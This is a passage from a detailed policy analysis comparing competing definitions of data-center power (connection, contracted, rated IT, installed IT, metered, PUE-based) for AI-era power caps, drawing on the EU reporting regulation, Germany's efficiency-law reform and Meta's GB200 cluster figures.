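# Nameplate, contracted, IT and metered power as competing definitions for a data-center cap

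## Where power is rated, contracted and metered between the grid and the chip

A data center is one or more buildings that house computers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. The largest ones train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The industry usually measures a data center's size in megawatts (MW), a unit of power, and lawmakers have begun to do the same. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), a reporting rule, covers data centers with at least 500 kilowatts (kW) of computing equipment. A power cap is either a limit in megawatts that a site, company or country may not exceed, or a threshold above which rules apply.

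A cap needs a definition of power because one data center can have several correct sizes in megawatts. Galaxy, a digital-asset company that also builds data centers, announced in July 2026 that it had completed the first phase of its Helios campus in West Texas. Galaxy says that phase has about 200 MW of "gross power" and 133 MW of "critical IT load", meaning the load from the computers (information technology, or IT). Its tenant, the cloud company CoreWeave, has leased 526 MW of IT load over three phases, which Galaxy equates with 800 MW gross, and the whole campus has approval for 1,630 MW. A law that stopped data centers at 150 MW would apply to the first phase if it counted gross power, but not if it counted IT load. If the drafter wrote only "150 megawatts", the courts would have to decide which measure to use.

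Power is the rate at which energy is used. A machine that draws 1 MW for an hour uses 1 megawatt-hour (MWh), and a year has 8,760 hours, so a site with a steady draw of 60 MW uses 525,600 MWh a year. Estimating a site's yearly energy from its capacity requires an assumption about how hard the site runs. *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), from the research and certification firm Uptime Institute, estimates that very large planned projects would use roughly 530 million MWh a year at 50% of planned capacity and about 850 million at 80%. A limit on yearly energy therefore limits a site's average power over the year, but not its peak on any given afternoon.

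### From the grid connection to the server hall

Electricity reaches a large site at the point of interconnection, where the grid company's lines end and the customer's equipment begins. The site's connection capacity is the most power it is allowed to draw there. The wires, breakers and transformers at that point limit this capacity, and the grid company may set it lower than they can carry. Both the grid company and the customer have the figure, which is in the connection agreement. It changes slowly because raising it tends to require new lines and transformers.

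Contracted capacity is the most power that the customer has reserved by agreement with its utility. It can be well below the connection capacity, and lowering it requires paperwork but no construction. Computing's *Datacentres accused of hoarding power capacity as AI demand surges*, an account of Uptime Institute research, reports that operators routinely request extra capacity, sometimes for growth that never comes. In company reports, "contracted" can have a wider meaning. CoreWeave's *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026) lists 1.5 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts) of "active" power and about 3.7 GW of "contracted" power, and the company's contract at Helios is a lease with a landlord, not a reservation with a utility.

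The utility's billing meter sits at or near the same point and records energy as it flows in. The metered peak is the highest average power over a short set interval, such as 15 minutes. The metered average is the energy over a long period, usually a year, divided by the length of that period. Because even the peak is an average, it can hide the rapid power swings of AI training. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that when thousands of chips in a training run pause together to exchange results, a site's power can fall from near full to an idle floor of 20–25% within seconds, then recover just as fast. A site that spent half of every minute at 70 MW and half at 20 MW would have a metered peak of 45 MW, although its transformers would have to carry 70 MW.

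On the customer's side, transformers and switchgear bring the voltage down. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power swings in AI training, traces the route from a 13,800-volt utility interface to about 1 volt at the processor. Every machine along the way has a nameplate rating, the maximum power that its maker prints on it or specifies for it. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Glossary* describes a nameplate as a metal tag with information including "power ratings under specified conditions". A cap on "nameplate capacity" is incomplete unless it specifies which machines it covers, because a cap on transformer nameplates would be very different from one on server nameplates.

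The backup supply comes next. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS), essentially a set of batteries with converters, carries the load until the site's generators start. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of energy storage, reports that generators in traditional data centers take a few seconds to start and can then run the site for several hours. All this equipment sits behind the utility's meter. On 10 July 2024 a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia led many data centers to switch to backup at once, and Mughees and colleagues report that about 1,500 MW of demand left the grid. That demand had moved to equipment that the utility does not meter. A cap based only on the utility's meter also leaves out any other on-site generation, meaning power that a site produces and uses without passing it through that meter.

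After the main switchboards, most of the power goes to the computers, while a side branch feeds chillers, pumps and fans. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a Meta data center with about 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 AI chips. A typical main switchboard there is rated at around 3 MW, of which the planners allotted 2.7 MW to computing and 0.3 MW to cooling. In summer, cooling exceeded its allotment for short periods.

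The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy of the site divided by the energy delivered to computing equipment, normally over a year. At a PUE of 1.25, the site uses a quarter of a megawatt-hour on everything else for each megawatt-hour delivered to the computers, so overhead is 20% of the total. The utility cannot calculate PUE from its own meter because the computing figure comes from meters that the operator owns. The European regulation has this figure measured at the UPS, though where to measure it is disputed.

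The computing branch also has a design limit, the rated IT load, which is the largest computing load that the building's power and cooling can support. Galaxy calls this critical IT load, and its leases show that landlords rent it out by the megawatt. The European Commission's definition adds that the building must handle the load "while providing the desired service availability". The same transformers and chillers can support a larger load if the operator accepts a greater risk of an outage, so the rated IT load depends on both the building and a decision by the operator, who also holds the figure.

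Meta's site shows how much a planning assumption can change the total. It has five buildings with four halls each and three main switchboards per hall, or sixty switchboards in all. Meta's older assumption of 2.5 MW of computing per switchboard gives 150 MW, the size Ardestani and colleagues state for the site. The newer assumption of 2.7 MW gives 162 MW. The switchboards' full ratings total about 180 MW.

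### From the rack to the chip

Smaller panels carry power from the switchboards to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. At Meta's site, the ratings of the panels below a switchboard can add up to more than the switchboard's own rating, which engineers call oversubscription. This works because racks rarely peak at the same moment and because software lowers the chips' power when a switchboard nears its limit. Someone drafting a cap would therefore get a higher total for the same site by adding up ratings near the racks than by adding up ratings near the grid.

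The installed IT rating is the sum of the nameplate ratings of the servers, storage and network equipment in place. A half-empty hall therefore has a high rated IT load and a low installed IT rating. The sum depends on how a server's maximum power is defined. Meta's engineers put one GB200 rack at 72.1 kW with every component at its limit, and at 56.0 kW after allowing for how hard each component actually works. They then budgeted 49.2 kW because the components seldom peak together. Rahkonen (2026), in *IT power utilization thresholds can incentivize server efficiency*, distinguishes three readings of maximum IT power: the nameplate, an estimate from the manufacturer's power calculator, and the capacity that the data center allots to the equipment. The choice has already caused a problem in a French tax proposal that would require sites to use at least 55% of their maximum IT power. Few if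 any data centers would meet that threshold if the maximum were nameplate power.

A company that fills a data center with its own servers can get the installed IT rating from its purchase records. In a colocation data center, tenants bring their own machines, so the landlord often lacks those records. Rahkonen reports that many tenants have resisted sharing such data even under a European legal duty.

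Inside the rack, power supplies convert alternating current to direct current, and regulators beside the chip lower it to about 1 volt. Mughees and colleagues put the losses at 4–6% in the power supplies and 8–12% in the regulators. Together, these losses turn 12–17% of the power entering the supplies into heat before it reaches a chip. Because they occur on the computing side of the operator's meters, they are included in IT power, and PUE does not count them as overhead.

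A chip's own power limit is a software setting. A GB200 can draw up to 1,200 watts, but Meta planned its site around 960 watts per chip and later settled on 1,020. Meta projected that lowering the limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would reduce a chip's performance by 5% and its power use by 16.7%, so the same supply could run more chips and do more work in total. A metered cap would give operators a strong reason to do the same. Under a nameplate cap, each chip would count as 1,200 watts whatever its setting, so lowering the setting would not make room for more chips. Only the operator can see the setting, and measuring the resulting power use takes some care. Meta's rack power supplies gave consistently higher readings than the more accurate sensors on its panels.

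### Spare equipment

Operators install more equipment than the load requires so that a failure or repair does not stop the computers. If the load needs N units, N+1 means one spare unit and 2N means a complete second set. *Mitigating Data Centers Load Risks and Enabling Grid Support Functions* (2026) describes a typical large site with N+1 transformers at the grid connection and, in each block of servers, another transformer, a diesel generator and two UPS systems.

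A site with a computing load of 80 MW needs eight 10 MW UPS units to carry it. Under N+1 the site has nine units, with nameplates totaling 90 MW, and under 2N it has sixteen, totaling 160 MW, but the load is still 80 MW. A cap on UPS nameplates would therefore fall hardest on the most cautious operator. The cheapest way to comply would be to remove the spares, which makes outages more likely without reducing computing. Adding up the nameplates of different kinds of equipment would be even worse, because the same megawatt passes through a transformer, then a UPS, then a distribution unit, and would be counted each time.

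*When the Metaverse Meets Carbon Neutrality* (2023), a survey, reports that data centers typically hold about 10–50% of their power resources in reserve. That range fits the arithmetic, since one spare in a set of ten is 10% of the total and full duplication is 50%.

There is still a case for counting spare equipment, because an operator can turn it into working capacity. *Flex*, a Microsoft paper by Zhang, Kumbhare and colleagues, describes the usual practice of holding redundant equipment back for failures and maintenance, and instead proposes data centers with no reserved power. When equipment fails, the operator cuts selected workloads that can tolerate an interruption. Microsoft's *Power Efficiency and Sustainability* states that the company has reduced reserved power to zero in its most modern data centers and freed hundreds of megawatts for customers. A cap that ignores spare equipment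 would have to account for load that grows this way while nameplate ratings stay the same.

### Load factor and utilization rate

People in the field often confuse load factor with utilization rate. Load factor measures how steadily a site runs, and is its average power divided by its own recorded peak. Utilization rate measures how fully the site runs, and is its average power divided by a capacity figure, such as the connection capacity or the contracted capacity. A utilization rate means little unless it is clear which capacity figure was used.

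In *The Puzzle of Low Data Center Utilization Rates* (2025), the energy researcher Tyler Norris uses an example to distinguish load factor, which is average load divided by peak load, from utilization rate, which is average load divided by capacity. If a site's peak is 80% of its capacity and its average load is 90% of that peak, its load factor is 90% and its utilization rate is 0.80 × 0.90, or 72%. A site with 500 MW of capacity would then average 360 MW and use about 3.2 million MWh a year. A planner who mistook the load factor for the utilization rate would expect 450 MW and about 3.9 million MWh.

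Norris collects statements from utilities, investors and analysts that data centers have a load factor of 90% or more, and argues that readers take them to mean near-full use of capacity. The looser term "utilization" is also common. The energy consultancy E3, for example, writes in *Large loads and data centers* that data centers typically run at "80-90% utilization". That figure would be unremarkable as a share of a site's own peak, but a much stronger claim as a share of the power the site reserves. Norris complains that there is barely any public data to settle such questions.

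Load factor and utilization rate both matter for a cap. Load factor compares a site's metered average with its metered peak, and utilization rate compares the power the site uses with the power it could use. An AI site can have a high load factor and a low utilization rate, meaning that its average is close to its peak but it uses much less power than it could.

### A reference site under a 75 MW cap

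The reference site, a hypothetical example of these gaps, has a 120 MW grid connection, and its operator has contracted for 100 MW. The halls can support 80 MW of computing, which at a PUE of 1.25 would use the whole contract (80 × 1.25 = 100). The racks are not quite full, so the installed IT rating is 72 MW. The servers never all draw their full nameplate power at once, and the site's metered peak is 70 MW, of which 56 MW goes to computing and 14 MW to cooling and losses. The site averages 60 MW over the year. A government then sets a cap of 75 MW.

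| Definition of power | Reference site | What it covers | Who holds the figure | Over 75 MW? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection capacity | 120 MW | Whole site | Grid company and operator | Yes |
| Contracted capacity | 100 MW | Whole site | Utility and operator | Yes |
| Rated IT load | 80 MW | Computing only | Operator or landlord | Yes |
| Installed IT rating | 72 MW | Computing only | Owners of the servers | No |
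| Metered peak | 70 MW | Whole site | Utility and operator | No |
| Metered average | 60 MW | Whole site | Utility and operator | No |

The largest figure is twice the smallest, with no cheating and no faulty meter. The site's load factor is 60/70, or 86%. Its utilization rate is 50% of connection capacity and 60% of contracted capacity. For computing alone the average is 48 MW, which is 60% of the rated IT load and 67% of the installed IT rating. (The 56 MW of computing at the peak is approximate, because PUE is a yearly ratio and cooling takes a larger share on a hot afternoon.)

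The table also mixes megawatts used for computing with megawatts drawn by the whole site. At this PUE, a 75 MW cap on computing corresponds to about 94 MW at the grid connection. The 72 MW of installed equipment is below the cap, but the whole site would need 90 MW if every server drew its nameplate power at once.

The operator's next step differs from row to row. Under a cap on contracted capacity, it could sign a new contract for 75 MW and run every server as before, since the site has never drawn more than 70 MW. To meet a cap on rated IT load, it would have to remove power or cooling equipment, or persuade the regulator to accept a lower rating for the same halls. A cap on the installed IT rating would leave room for 3 MW of new servers. A cap on the metered average would leave the most room, because at the same load factor the operator could raise the site's average to 75 MW and its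 peak to 87.5 MW, a quarter more than today, and still comply.

All six figures assume an agreed aggregation rule, which determines which buildings, meters and owners count as one facility. Meta's 150 MW site consists of five buildings of about 30 MW each and is part of a planned 1 GW cluster. Each building would be within a 75 MW cap per building, but the site would be at twice the limit if the same cap applied per site. The European regulation allows a data center to be "one structure or a group of structures" but has the operators on a campus report each data center separately, so five such buildings could plausibly be reported as one data center or five.

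## Installed IT rating: the European 500 kW threshold and what AI servers draw

The European Union bases its main reporting rule for data centers on the installed IT rating. The 2024 delegated regulation requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of "installed information technology power demand" to report each site's size, energy, water and waste heat to a European database every year. The regulation does not limit power, but it is useful to anyone drafting a cap because the European Commission had to settle many of the questions that a limit on computing equipment raises, though it left an important one open.

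### What counts toward the 500 kW

The Commission defines installed IT power demand as "the sum of the nominal power demand" of the network equipment, servers and storage in the computer rooms. The sum excludes chillers, transformers and UPS units, so two sites with the same servers have the same figure even if one is less efficient. Spare computing equipment counts at its full nominal power if it is installed in a rack, even when switched off, but not if it is kept in a storeroom.

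A server's nominal power is the same at full load and when idle, so an operator cannot get under the threshold by pausing a training run or moving work to the night. An inspector with the purchase records and access to the halls could check the total without reading a meter. These are advantages for a cap meant to limit how much computing a company could do, rather than how much it did last year.

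The figure can change during the year as operators add servers. When it does, the regulation requires operators to report a weighted average. It doesn't state the weights, though time is the natural choice. Suppose a data center holds 300 kW of equipment from January to September and 1,000 kW from October to December. Weighted by time, its average is 475 kW (0.75 × 300 + 0.25 × 1,000), although it ends the year at twice the threshold. The averaging rule applies to the figure that operators report, but the article that sets the 500 kW threshold has no such rule and names no date, so this operator could argue that it does not have to report at all.

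Averaging power over the year at worst delays a report by a year under a reporting duty, but it would do more damage in a cap. An operator could run 50 MW of servers for six months and 100 MW for the next six, and still comply with a 75 MW limit. Elsewhere in the regulation, the Commission uses a fixed date, requiring operators to report the computing capacity of the servers in place on 31 December. A hall that was half empty for most of the year but full by that date can therefore report its full computing capacity alongside a power figure averaged over the whole year.

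### When the operator does not know what its tenants installed

A colocation operator may not know the nominal power of its tenants' machines. If it cannot determine the installed figure, the Commission allows it to report the rated IT load instead, but it must state which of the two it used. The regulation does not specify what an operator has to try before concluding that it cannot determine the installed figure.

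Rated IT load can be much higher or lower than the installed IT rating it substitutes for. A new building with power and cooling for 5 MW of computing might hold only 400 kW of servers in its first year, so its installed IT rating would be below the 500 kW threshold while its rated IT load was ten times the threshold. In a full AI hall, rated IT load can be too low. At Meta's budget of 49.2 kW per GB200 rack, a 10 MW hall would hold 203 racks with a total installed IT rating of 14.6 MW (203 × 72.1 kW), but a landlord using the substitute would report 10 MW.

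The substitute also appears only in the annex on what to report, while the threshold refers only to installed equipment. On a literal reading, a landlord that does not know what its tenants installed does not know whether the regulation applies to it. A careful landlord would report anyway. One that preferred not to could wait for someone to prove, with evidence the tenants hold, that the servers in its halls add up to 500 kW.

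The reference site has 72 MW of installed equipment and a rated IT load of 80 MW. Under a 75 MW cap with the European wording, it complies if the operator can list its servers, but exceeds the cap if the operator cannot, because the rated load is then used instead. The landlord therefore has a good reason to collect the tenants' figures, whereas the landlord of the overfilled 10 MW hall has a reason not to ask, because the rated load there is lower than the installed total.

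Nobody outside government can see how often operators use the substitute, because the Commission and the member states keep individual reports confidential and publish totals for each country and for the Union. These include total installed IT power but don't separate the two measures, so they may add quantities of different kinds. The largest public size class, "very large", covers everything above 10 MW, so it would not distinguish a 12 MW data center from Meta's 150 MW site.

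The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), a draft revision from March 2026, leaves the installed figure and its substitute as they are. It adds a field for operators to name any certification scheme under which a third party validates their monitoring and reporting. The field would let the Commission tell checked figures from unchecked ones, but it would not require operators to get certified. The draft also has an entry for data centers that have not yet opened. A building without servers has no installed IT rating, so its rated IT load is presumably the only figure its operator could give.

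### Several data centers on one campus

According to the regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, data centers on one campus should have separate reports, and so should those in different places, even if they belong to the same company. No article adds up the data centers that one company owns.

Ten data centers on one campus with 450 kW of equipment each would total 4.5 MW, nine times the threshold, but none would have to report. If the operator registered them as one group of structures, they would count as a single 4.5 MW data center and the operator would have to report. The text gives little guidance on which choice is right. Few companies would redesign a campus to avoid an annual form, but under a cap that stopped construction at 75 MW, the legal boundary between two buildings could be worth billions of dollars.

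The regulation makes the building's operator responsible for reporting, so a colocation data center counts as one data center however many tenants it has. An AI developer that rents 20 MW in each of five such buildings has 100 MW of equipment, but no report contains that total. A cap on companies rather than sites would require a total for each server owner, which the European database does not include.

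### Germany's move from connected load to installed IT

Germany is an example of a government changing the definition and the number together. Its Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 covers data centers from 300 kW of non-redundant nominal connected load, according to the German Datacenter Association's industry position paper, *Position zum Entwurf eines „Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie“* (2026). This measure is close to connection capacity and covers the whole site, including cooling. It excludes spare supply, so a site with two 300 kW feeds, each able to carry the full load alone, counts as 300 kW, not 600 kW.

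A ministry draft of April 2026 replaced the threshold of 300 kW of connected load with one of 500 kW of installed IT, to match the European threshold. The change is larger than the nominal increase of two thirds because the old figure included cooling and the new one does not. At a PUE of 1.3, a site with 300 kW of connected load has about 230 kW for its computers (300 ÷ 1.3). A site whose computers draw 500 kW needs 650 kW in all, so the threshold would more than double when measured at the same point.

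The association welcomed the change as a return to the European level. It also asked the ministry to apply the thresholds consistently throughout the law, but the bill that followed still has several. The Bundesregierung's bill of 25 June, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026), includes the 500 kW threshold in its definition of a data center, so a smaller facility does not count as one under the act. From 1 MW of installed IT, an operator needs a certified or validated energy management system. An operator must also study possible uses for waste heat above 1 MW of "nominal total energy input", which covers the whole site. At a PUE of 1.3, a data center with 800 kW of computing load would have a total input of 1.04 MW and would need the study but not the certification or validation. Tenants have energy management duties from 50 kW of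 installed IT. A cap could use a similar tenant threshold to cover AI developers that rent their space.

The bill is also vaguer than the European text it follows. Its definition refers, in translation, to the "electrical power of the installed information technology", but omits the word "nominal" and gives no rule for adding machines together. For the national register, the government would collect installed power and the nominal connected load of the IT separately, and sort data centers into size classes by connected IT load. An operator with 600 kW of connected IT load and 450 kW of servers would be in a size class above 500 kW, but the law would not cover it.

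The change had not taken effect by late October 2026. The economy ministry opened its consultation on 9 April (German Energy Agency, dena, 2026), and the cabinet approved the bill on 24 June. The Bundesrat (2026), the chamber of the German states, welcomed the planned requirements for data centers in its opinion of 10 July. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, first debated the bill on the night of 24–25 September, according to the industry statement *Bitkom zur Novelle des Energieeffizienzgesetzes* (2026). *Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz* (Oder, 2026) reported on 5 October that environmental groups and the industry disagreed ahead of the committee hearing. On 23 October, the critical guest article *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt* (Burtscher, 2026) still described the looser rules as something the government wanted to introduce.

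#### How many sites the new threshold would release

The trade magazine cloudmagazin (2026) expects "numerous smaller facilities" to leave the law's scope, and reports that criticism of the bill has focused on waste heat. Germany's register of data centers contained 463 sites, and in its cost estimate the German government counts about 195 with more than 500 kW of connected IT load. The 195 may be all the sites above 500 kW or only those that also have a PUE over 1.4, which the surrounding passage discusses. Either way, at most about 268 registered sites, or 58% of the register, can be at or below 500 kW.

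Those sites account for very little power. The 195 larger ones have 1,281 MW of connected IT load, an average of 6.6 MW each. Even if all 268 others were at 500 kW, they would add only 134 MW. The new threshold could therefore exempt more than half of the registered sites and still cover over 90% of the registered load, which is reasonable if the purpose is to track electricity use.

These bounds have two weaknesses. The government counted by connected IT load, while the law would apply to installed IT, so some large buildings with few servers would drop out as well. The register is also incomplete. The bill cites an industry figure of 1,200 data centers in Germany. Elsewhere, the government assumes that nearly 500 have a total input above 1 MW, which is more than the register lists across all sizes.

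In its estimate for new buildings, the government assumes, perhaps unintentionally, that builders will stop just short of the threshold. It expects about 16 new data centers a year with less than 500 kW of connected IT load. To calculate their savings from cheaper air cooling, it assigns each one 499 kW and a saving of €5,500 per kilowatt, then assumes that 70% will choose air cooling. The printed total of €43.9 million omits the 70% adjustment. Including it gives a saving of about €30.7 million a year, or €2.7 million for each 499 kW data center that switches. That saving gives builders a strong reason to stay below 500 kW, and a cap that blocked whole projects would give them a much stronger one.

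### What a rated kilowatt draws

AI servers are rated for more power than they can draw, by an amount that depends on the design, so a threshold based on nominal power overcounts their load. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports the power drawn by a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips while it trained an image classifier and a language model. The manufacturer rates the server at 10.2 kW, but it drew at most about 8.4 kW, or 82% of the rating, with the chips close to fully used.

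This is weak evidence about a whole data center because it comes from one older-generation server running two kinds of training. Still, some gap between rated and actual power draw is expected because a server's components seldom peak together.

These servers' measured peak is 82% of their rated power, a large enough difference to determine whether a site crosses the European threshold. An operator could install 49 of them, with a combined rating of 499.8 kW, before the fiftieth made the site subject to the regulation. Those 49 servers would draw at most about 412 kW of IT power. If the threshold were based on measured peak, the operator could install 59 servers, totaling 495.6 kW, and the sixtieth would cross it.

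The same ratio narrows the German gap a little. If a data center has 500 kW of installed servers that peak at about 82% of their rating, they draw 412 kW. At a PUE of 1.3, the whole site then needs about 535 kW, compared with 650 kW under the simple conversion. The lower figure is still well above the old threshold of 300 kW, so the conclusion about the German change holds, but the size of the change depends on how much of their rated power the servers draw.

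Newer equipment can run further below its nameplate. Meta budgets 49.2 kW for a GB200 rack, which is 68% of the 72.1 kW that its components could draw together. Latif and colleagues' percentage is based on the recorded peak of one machine, whereas Meta's is based on a planning figure for thousands of racks. The reference site is between the two at 78%, since its 72 MW of installed equipment draws 56 MW for computing at its peak.

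A site at a 75 MW cap on the installed IT rating would draw 62 MW for computing if its servers peak at 82% of their rating, and about 77 MW in total at a PUE of 1.25. With racks that follow Meta's budget, it would draw 51 MW for computing and 64 MW in total. Because the gap between rating and peak draw varies by design, a drafter can't compensate for it simply by setting a higher limit. Two companies with the same peak draw can have quite different installed ratings, and the cap would bind the one whose equipment has more headroom.

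Average power is lower still. Rahkonen found that few if any data centers would average 55% of their nameplate IT power, so most leave more than 45% of it unused over a year. AI training probably comes closer to the rating while it runs, but when a run pauses, the site's power drops sharply while its installed IT rating stays the same. Multiplying a country's installed total by the 8,760 hours in a year would therefore overestimate its data centers' electricity use, perhaps by a factor of two.

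The European reports allow a better estimate because operators report the yearly energy use of their IT equipment alongside its installed power rating. Dividing that energy by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the average power, and dividing the average power by the installed rating gives a utilization rate. Operators do not report peak power, so the European Commission can calculate average utilization but not how close the equipment came to its rating.

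### Adjustable chip limits and the meaning of "nominal"

The regulation doesn't define "nominal power demand". This hardly mattered for older servers, whose maximum power was fixed, but an AI chip's limit is a software setting. An operator that has set its GB200 chips to the 960 watts in Meta's plan could report either that number or the maker's 1,200 watts and believe it had followed the rule.

The wording gives some support to both answers. In ordinary engineering use, a nominal value is the one that designates the equipment, which favors the maker's figure. But the Commission refers to the manufacturer explicitly elsewhere in the same annex. A server's performance is the rating "as declared in the manufacturer information", and storage capacity is the sum that the device's manufacturer declares. The definition of nominal power demand doesn't mention the manufacturer, and it also lacks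 the word "maximum", which the Commission included when it defined the rated IT load by "maximum load". An operator's lawyer could argue that both omissions were deliberate. The maker's figure is probably the better reading, but the question is open enough that a company with a large project at stake would contest it.

Meta's rack figures show how much the answer matters. The table applies three ways of rating a GB200 rack to the European threshold, a 75 MW cap, and a site with 1,000 such racks, which is about the size of the reference site.

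| Basis for the rack's rating | One rack | Most racks below 500 kW | Most racks under a 75 MW cap | 1,000 racks count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every component at its limit | 72.1 kW | 6 | 1,040 | 72.1 MW |
| Allowance for how hard each component works | 56.0 kW | 8 | 1,339 | 56.0 MW |
| Meta's planning budget | 49.2 kW | 10 | 1,524 | 49.2 MW |

An operator that could use its own planning budget would fit 47% more of the same racks under the cap than one that had to add up component limits.

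#### How much computing a lower limit buys

Twelve kilowatts can power ten GB200 chips at 1,200 watts each or twelve at 1,000 watts. Meta projected a 5% loss of performance at the lower setting, so the twelve would do as much work as 11.4 chips at 1,200 watts, or 14% more than the ten. This comparison counts only the power used by the chips themselves.

The gain for a whole data center is smaller, because the processors, memory, network equipment and power conversion that support each chip also draw power. Meta's site has about 83,000 chips and 150 MW for computing, or roughly 1,800 watts per chip. If 960 of those watts go to the chip, about 850 go to everything else. The total would then be about 2,050 watts with the chip at 1,200 watts, and about 1,850 with the chip at 1,000. Moving from the higher setting to the lower would cut total power by about 10% and performance by 5%, so computing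 per megawatt would rise by about 5%. This assumes that the other equipment draws the same power at both settings. If it draws less when the chips slow down, the gain is larger.

The extra computing is also expensive. To use all the freed power, the operator must buy about 11% more chips, with their servers, to do 5% more work. A company that can get more electricity would rarely choose this, but under a binding cap the alternative is no extra computing. A power limit therefore does not fix the amount of computing at a site, although on Meta's numbers this way of adding more yields little and costs a lot.

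#### How an operator could use the setting

A larger problem arises if the operator's setting counts as the nominal figure under the cap. The operator could lower the limit, use the capacity this frees under the cap to add servers, and later raise the limit again with a software command. Using the same estimate of 850 watts for everything but the chip, a site that counts as 75 MW with its chips at 960 watts would count as 85 MW with them at 1,200. The reference site could reach only 80 MW, because its power and cooling support no more, but a site with larger halls would not be constrained in this way.

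Yearly energy data would reveal a false declaration only if the site's average power exceeded its declared rating. A site that declares 75 MW of installed equipment cannot use more than 657,000 MWh for computing in a year, so a higher reading at the UPS would prove the declaration false. But if the site's true rating were 85 MW and it ran at 80% of that, it would average 68 MW and its report would look normal. To detect the discrepancy, an inspector would need the metered peak of the computing equipment or a trustworthy record of the chips' settings, and the European database has neither.

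Using the maker's maximum closes this route, but it gives no credit to a company that permanently lowers its chips' power limits. That is a serious drawback in a rule meant to save electricity. It is easier to justify in a cap meant to limit how much computing a site could do, because the owner can return a chip to full power in seconds.

Manufacturers could also respond by selling the same chip under two model names, one with a printed maximum of 1,200 watts and one with 1,000. Data centers near the limit would buy the lower-rated model. The cap would work as intended if that chip physically could not draw more than 1,000 watts. But if the maximum is set only by firmware that the owner can replace, the printed number is no more reliable than the operator's own setting, and the cap would have to specify who may change the firmware and who checks that nobody has.

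## Power usage effectiveness: the German limit and the conversion from site power to IT power

A utility's meter records the power used by a whole site, while the European threshold counts only the power used by the computers. PUE, the ratio of the first to the second, converts one figure into the other. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 also limits PUE, and the dispute over loosening that limit has exposed weaknesses that any cap relying on PUE would share.

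### Three places to read the computers' energy

The European Commission calculates PUE over a calendar year and refers operators to EN 50600-4-2, the European standard on PUE, for measuring total and IT energy. Operators measure total energy where each supply enters the site and include backup generators, so the total can exceed the utility's meter reading.

The standard has three categories for IT energy. Category 1 takes the reading at the output of the UPS, category 2 at the output of the power distribution units that feed the racks, and category 3 at the input of the servers. Some electricity turns into heat between each point and the next, so a reading farther from the servers counts more of these losses as IT energy and makes the ratio lower.

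At the reference site, 80 of every 100 MWh leave the UPS. The assumed losses in the table are 4% of the energy entering the UPS, 2% of that entering the distribution units, and 1% of that entering the last cables.

| Where the operator reads IT energy | IT energy per 100 MWh of site energy | PUE |
|---|---|---|
| UPS input (not a category in the standard) | 83.3 MWh | 1.20 |
| UPS output (category 1) | 80.0 MWh | 1.25 |
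| Distribution unit output (category 2) | 78.4 MWh | 1.28 |
| Server input (category 3) | 77.6 MWh | 1.29 |

The first row is there because the regulation requires operators to measure "at every" UPS, but only the standard specifies which side. An operator that metered the wrong side would report a PUE of 1.20, which is also the German limit for new sites.

The Commission chose category 1. If a data center has no UPS, its operator can measure at the distribution units, use category 2, or pick "a measurement point that data centres will specify". Some operators now put batteries in the racks instead of installing a central UPS, and on a literal reading they could choose their own point. The published averages don't show which point they chose, but an inspector could find out, because operators must keep a record of their meters and measurement points for ten years.

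### What a site cap allows in computing

Dividing a site's power by its PUE gives its IT power, and multiplying IT power by PUE gives the site's power.

| PUE | IT power under a 100 MW site cap | Site power under a 75 MW IT cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 90.9 MW | 82.5 MW |
| 1.2 | 83.3 MW | 90.0 MW |
| 1.3 | 76.9 MW | 97.5 MW |
| 1.5 | 66.7 MW | 112.5 MW |

Under the site cap, the operator with a PUE of 1.1 can run 36% more computing than the one at 1.5. At roughly 1,800 watts per chip, as at Meta's site, the 24 MW difference would power about 13,000 more GB200 chips. Operators can therefore gain computing under a site cap by cooling more efficiently. That is a good result if the cap is meant to protect the grid, which carries 100 MW in either case, but if it is meant to limit AI, computing can grow for years within the cap.

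This growth is limited because total energy includes IT energy, so PUE cannot fall below 1. A site at 1.25 can increase its IT power by at most 25%, and a site at 1.1 by at most 10%. A drafter could allow for this in advance by setting the site cap as if every operator had a PUE of 1.

An IT cap does not count power used for cooling. In the table, the operator with a PUE of 1.5 draws 30 MW more from the grid than the operator with a PUE of 1.1 for the same 75 MW of computing. The less efficient operator could still lower its electricity bill by improving its PUE, but the cap gives it no additional incentive to do so.

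German data suggest that real sites differ about as much as the rows of the table. According to *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, the German Environment Agency found that just over a third of sites already meet future legal limits on PUE, while another third of those reporting individually are above 1.5. The national register behind these figures is incomplete, and operators with a poor PUE have the most reason to stay out of it, so actual PUEs could be worse.

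### The German limit and the argument over design PUE

The 2023 act requires data centers that open from 1 July 2026 to have an annual average PUE of at most 1.2. Older sites must reach 1.5 by July 2027 and 1.3 by July 2030. *Data centre update*, a note by the law firm Gleiss Lutz, compares these limits with the government's reform proposals.

The economy ministry's draft of April 2026 relaxed all three limits, to 1.3 for new sites and to 1.6 and then 1.4 for older ones. It would also let operators of new sites comply by showing that they had planned and built the site to meet the limit with its IT at 80% utilization or more. The industry calls the PUE a site is designed to meet its design PUE. The ministry's reason for this option was that colocation landlords do not control how heavily their tenants use the servers.

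#### Why a half-empty site has a worse ratio

Part of a data center's power overhead is fixed. Transformers lose some power even when lightly loaded, and pumps and fans often have a minimum speed. When fewer computers are running, this fixed overhead is a larger share of the site's total power.

Consider a hall built for 80 MW of computing, with 8 MW of fixed overhead and a further 10% of whatever the computers draw.

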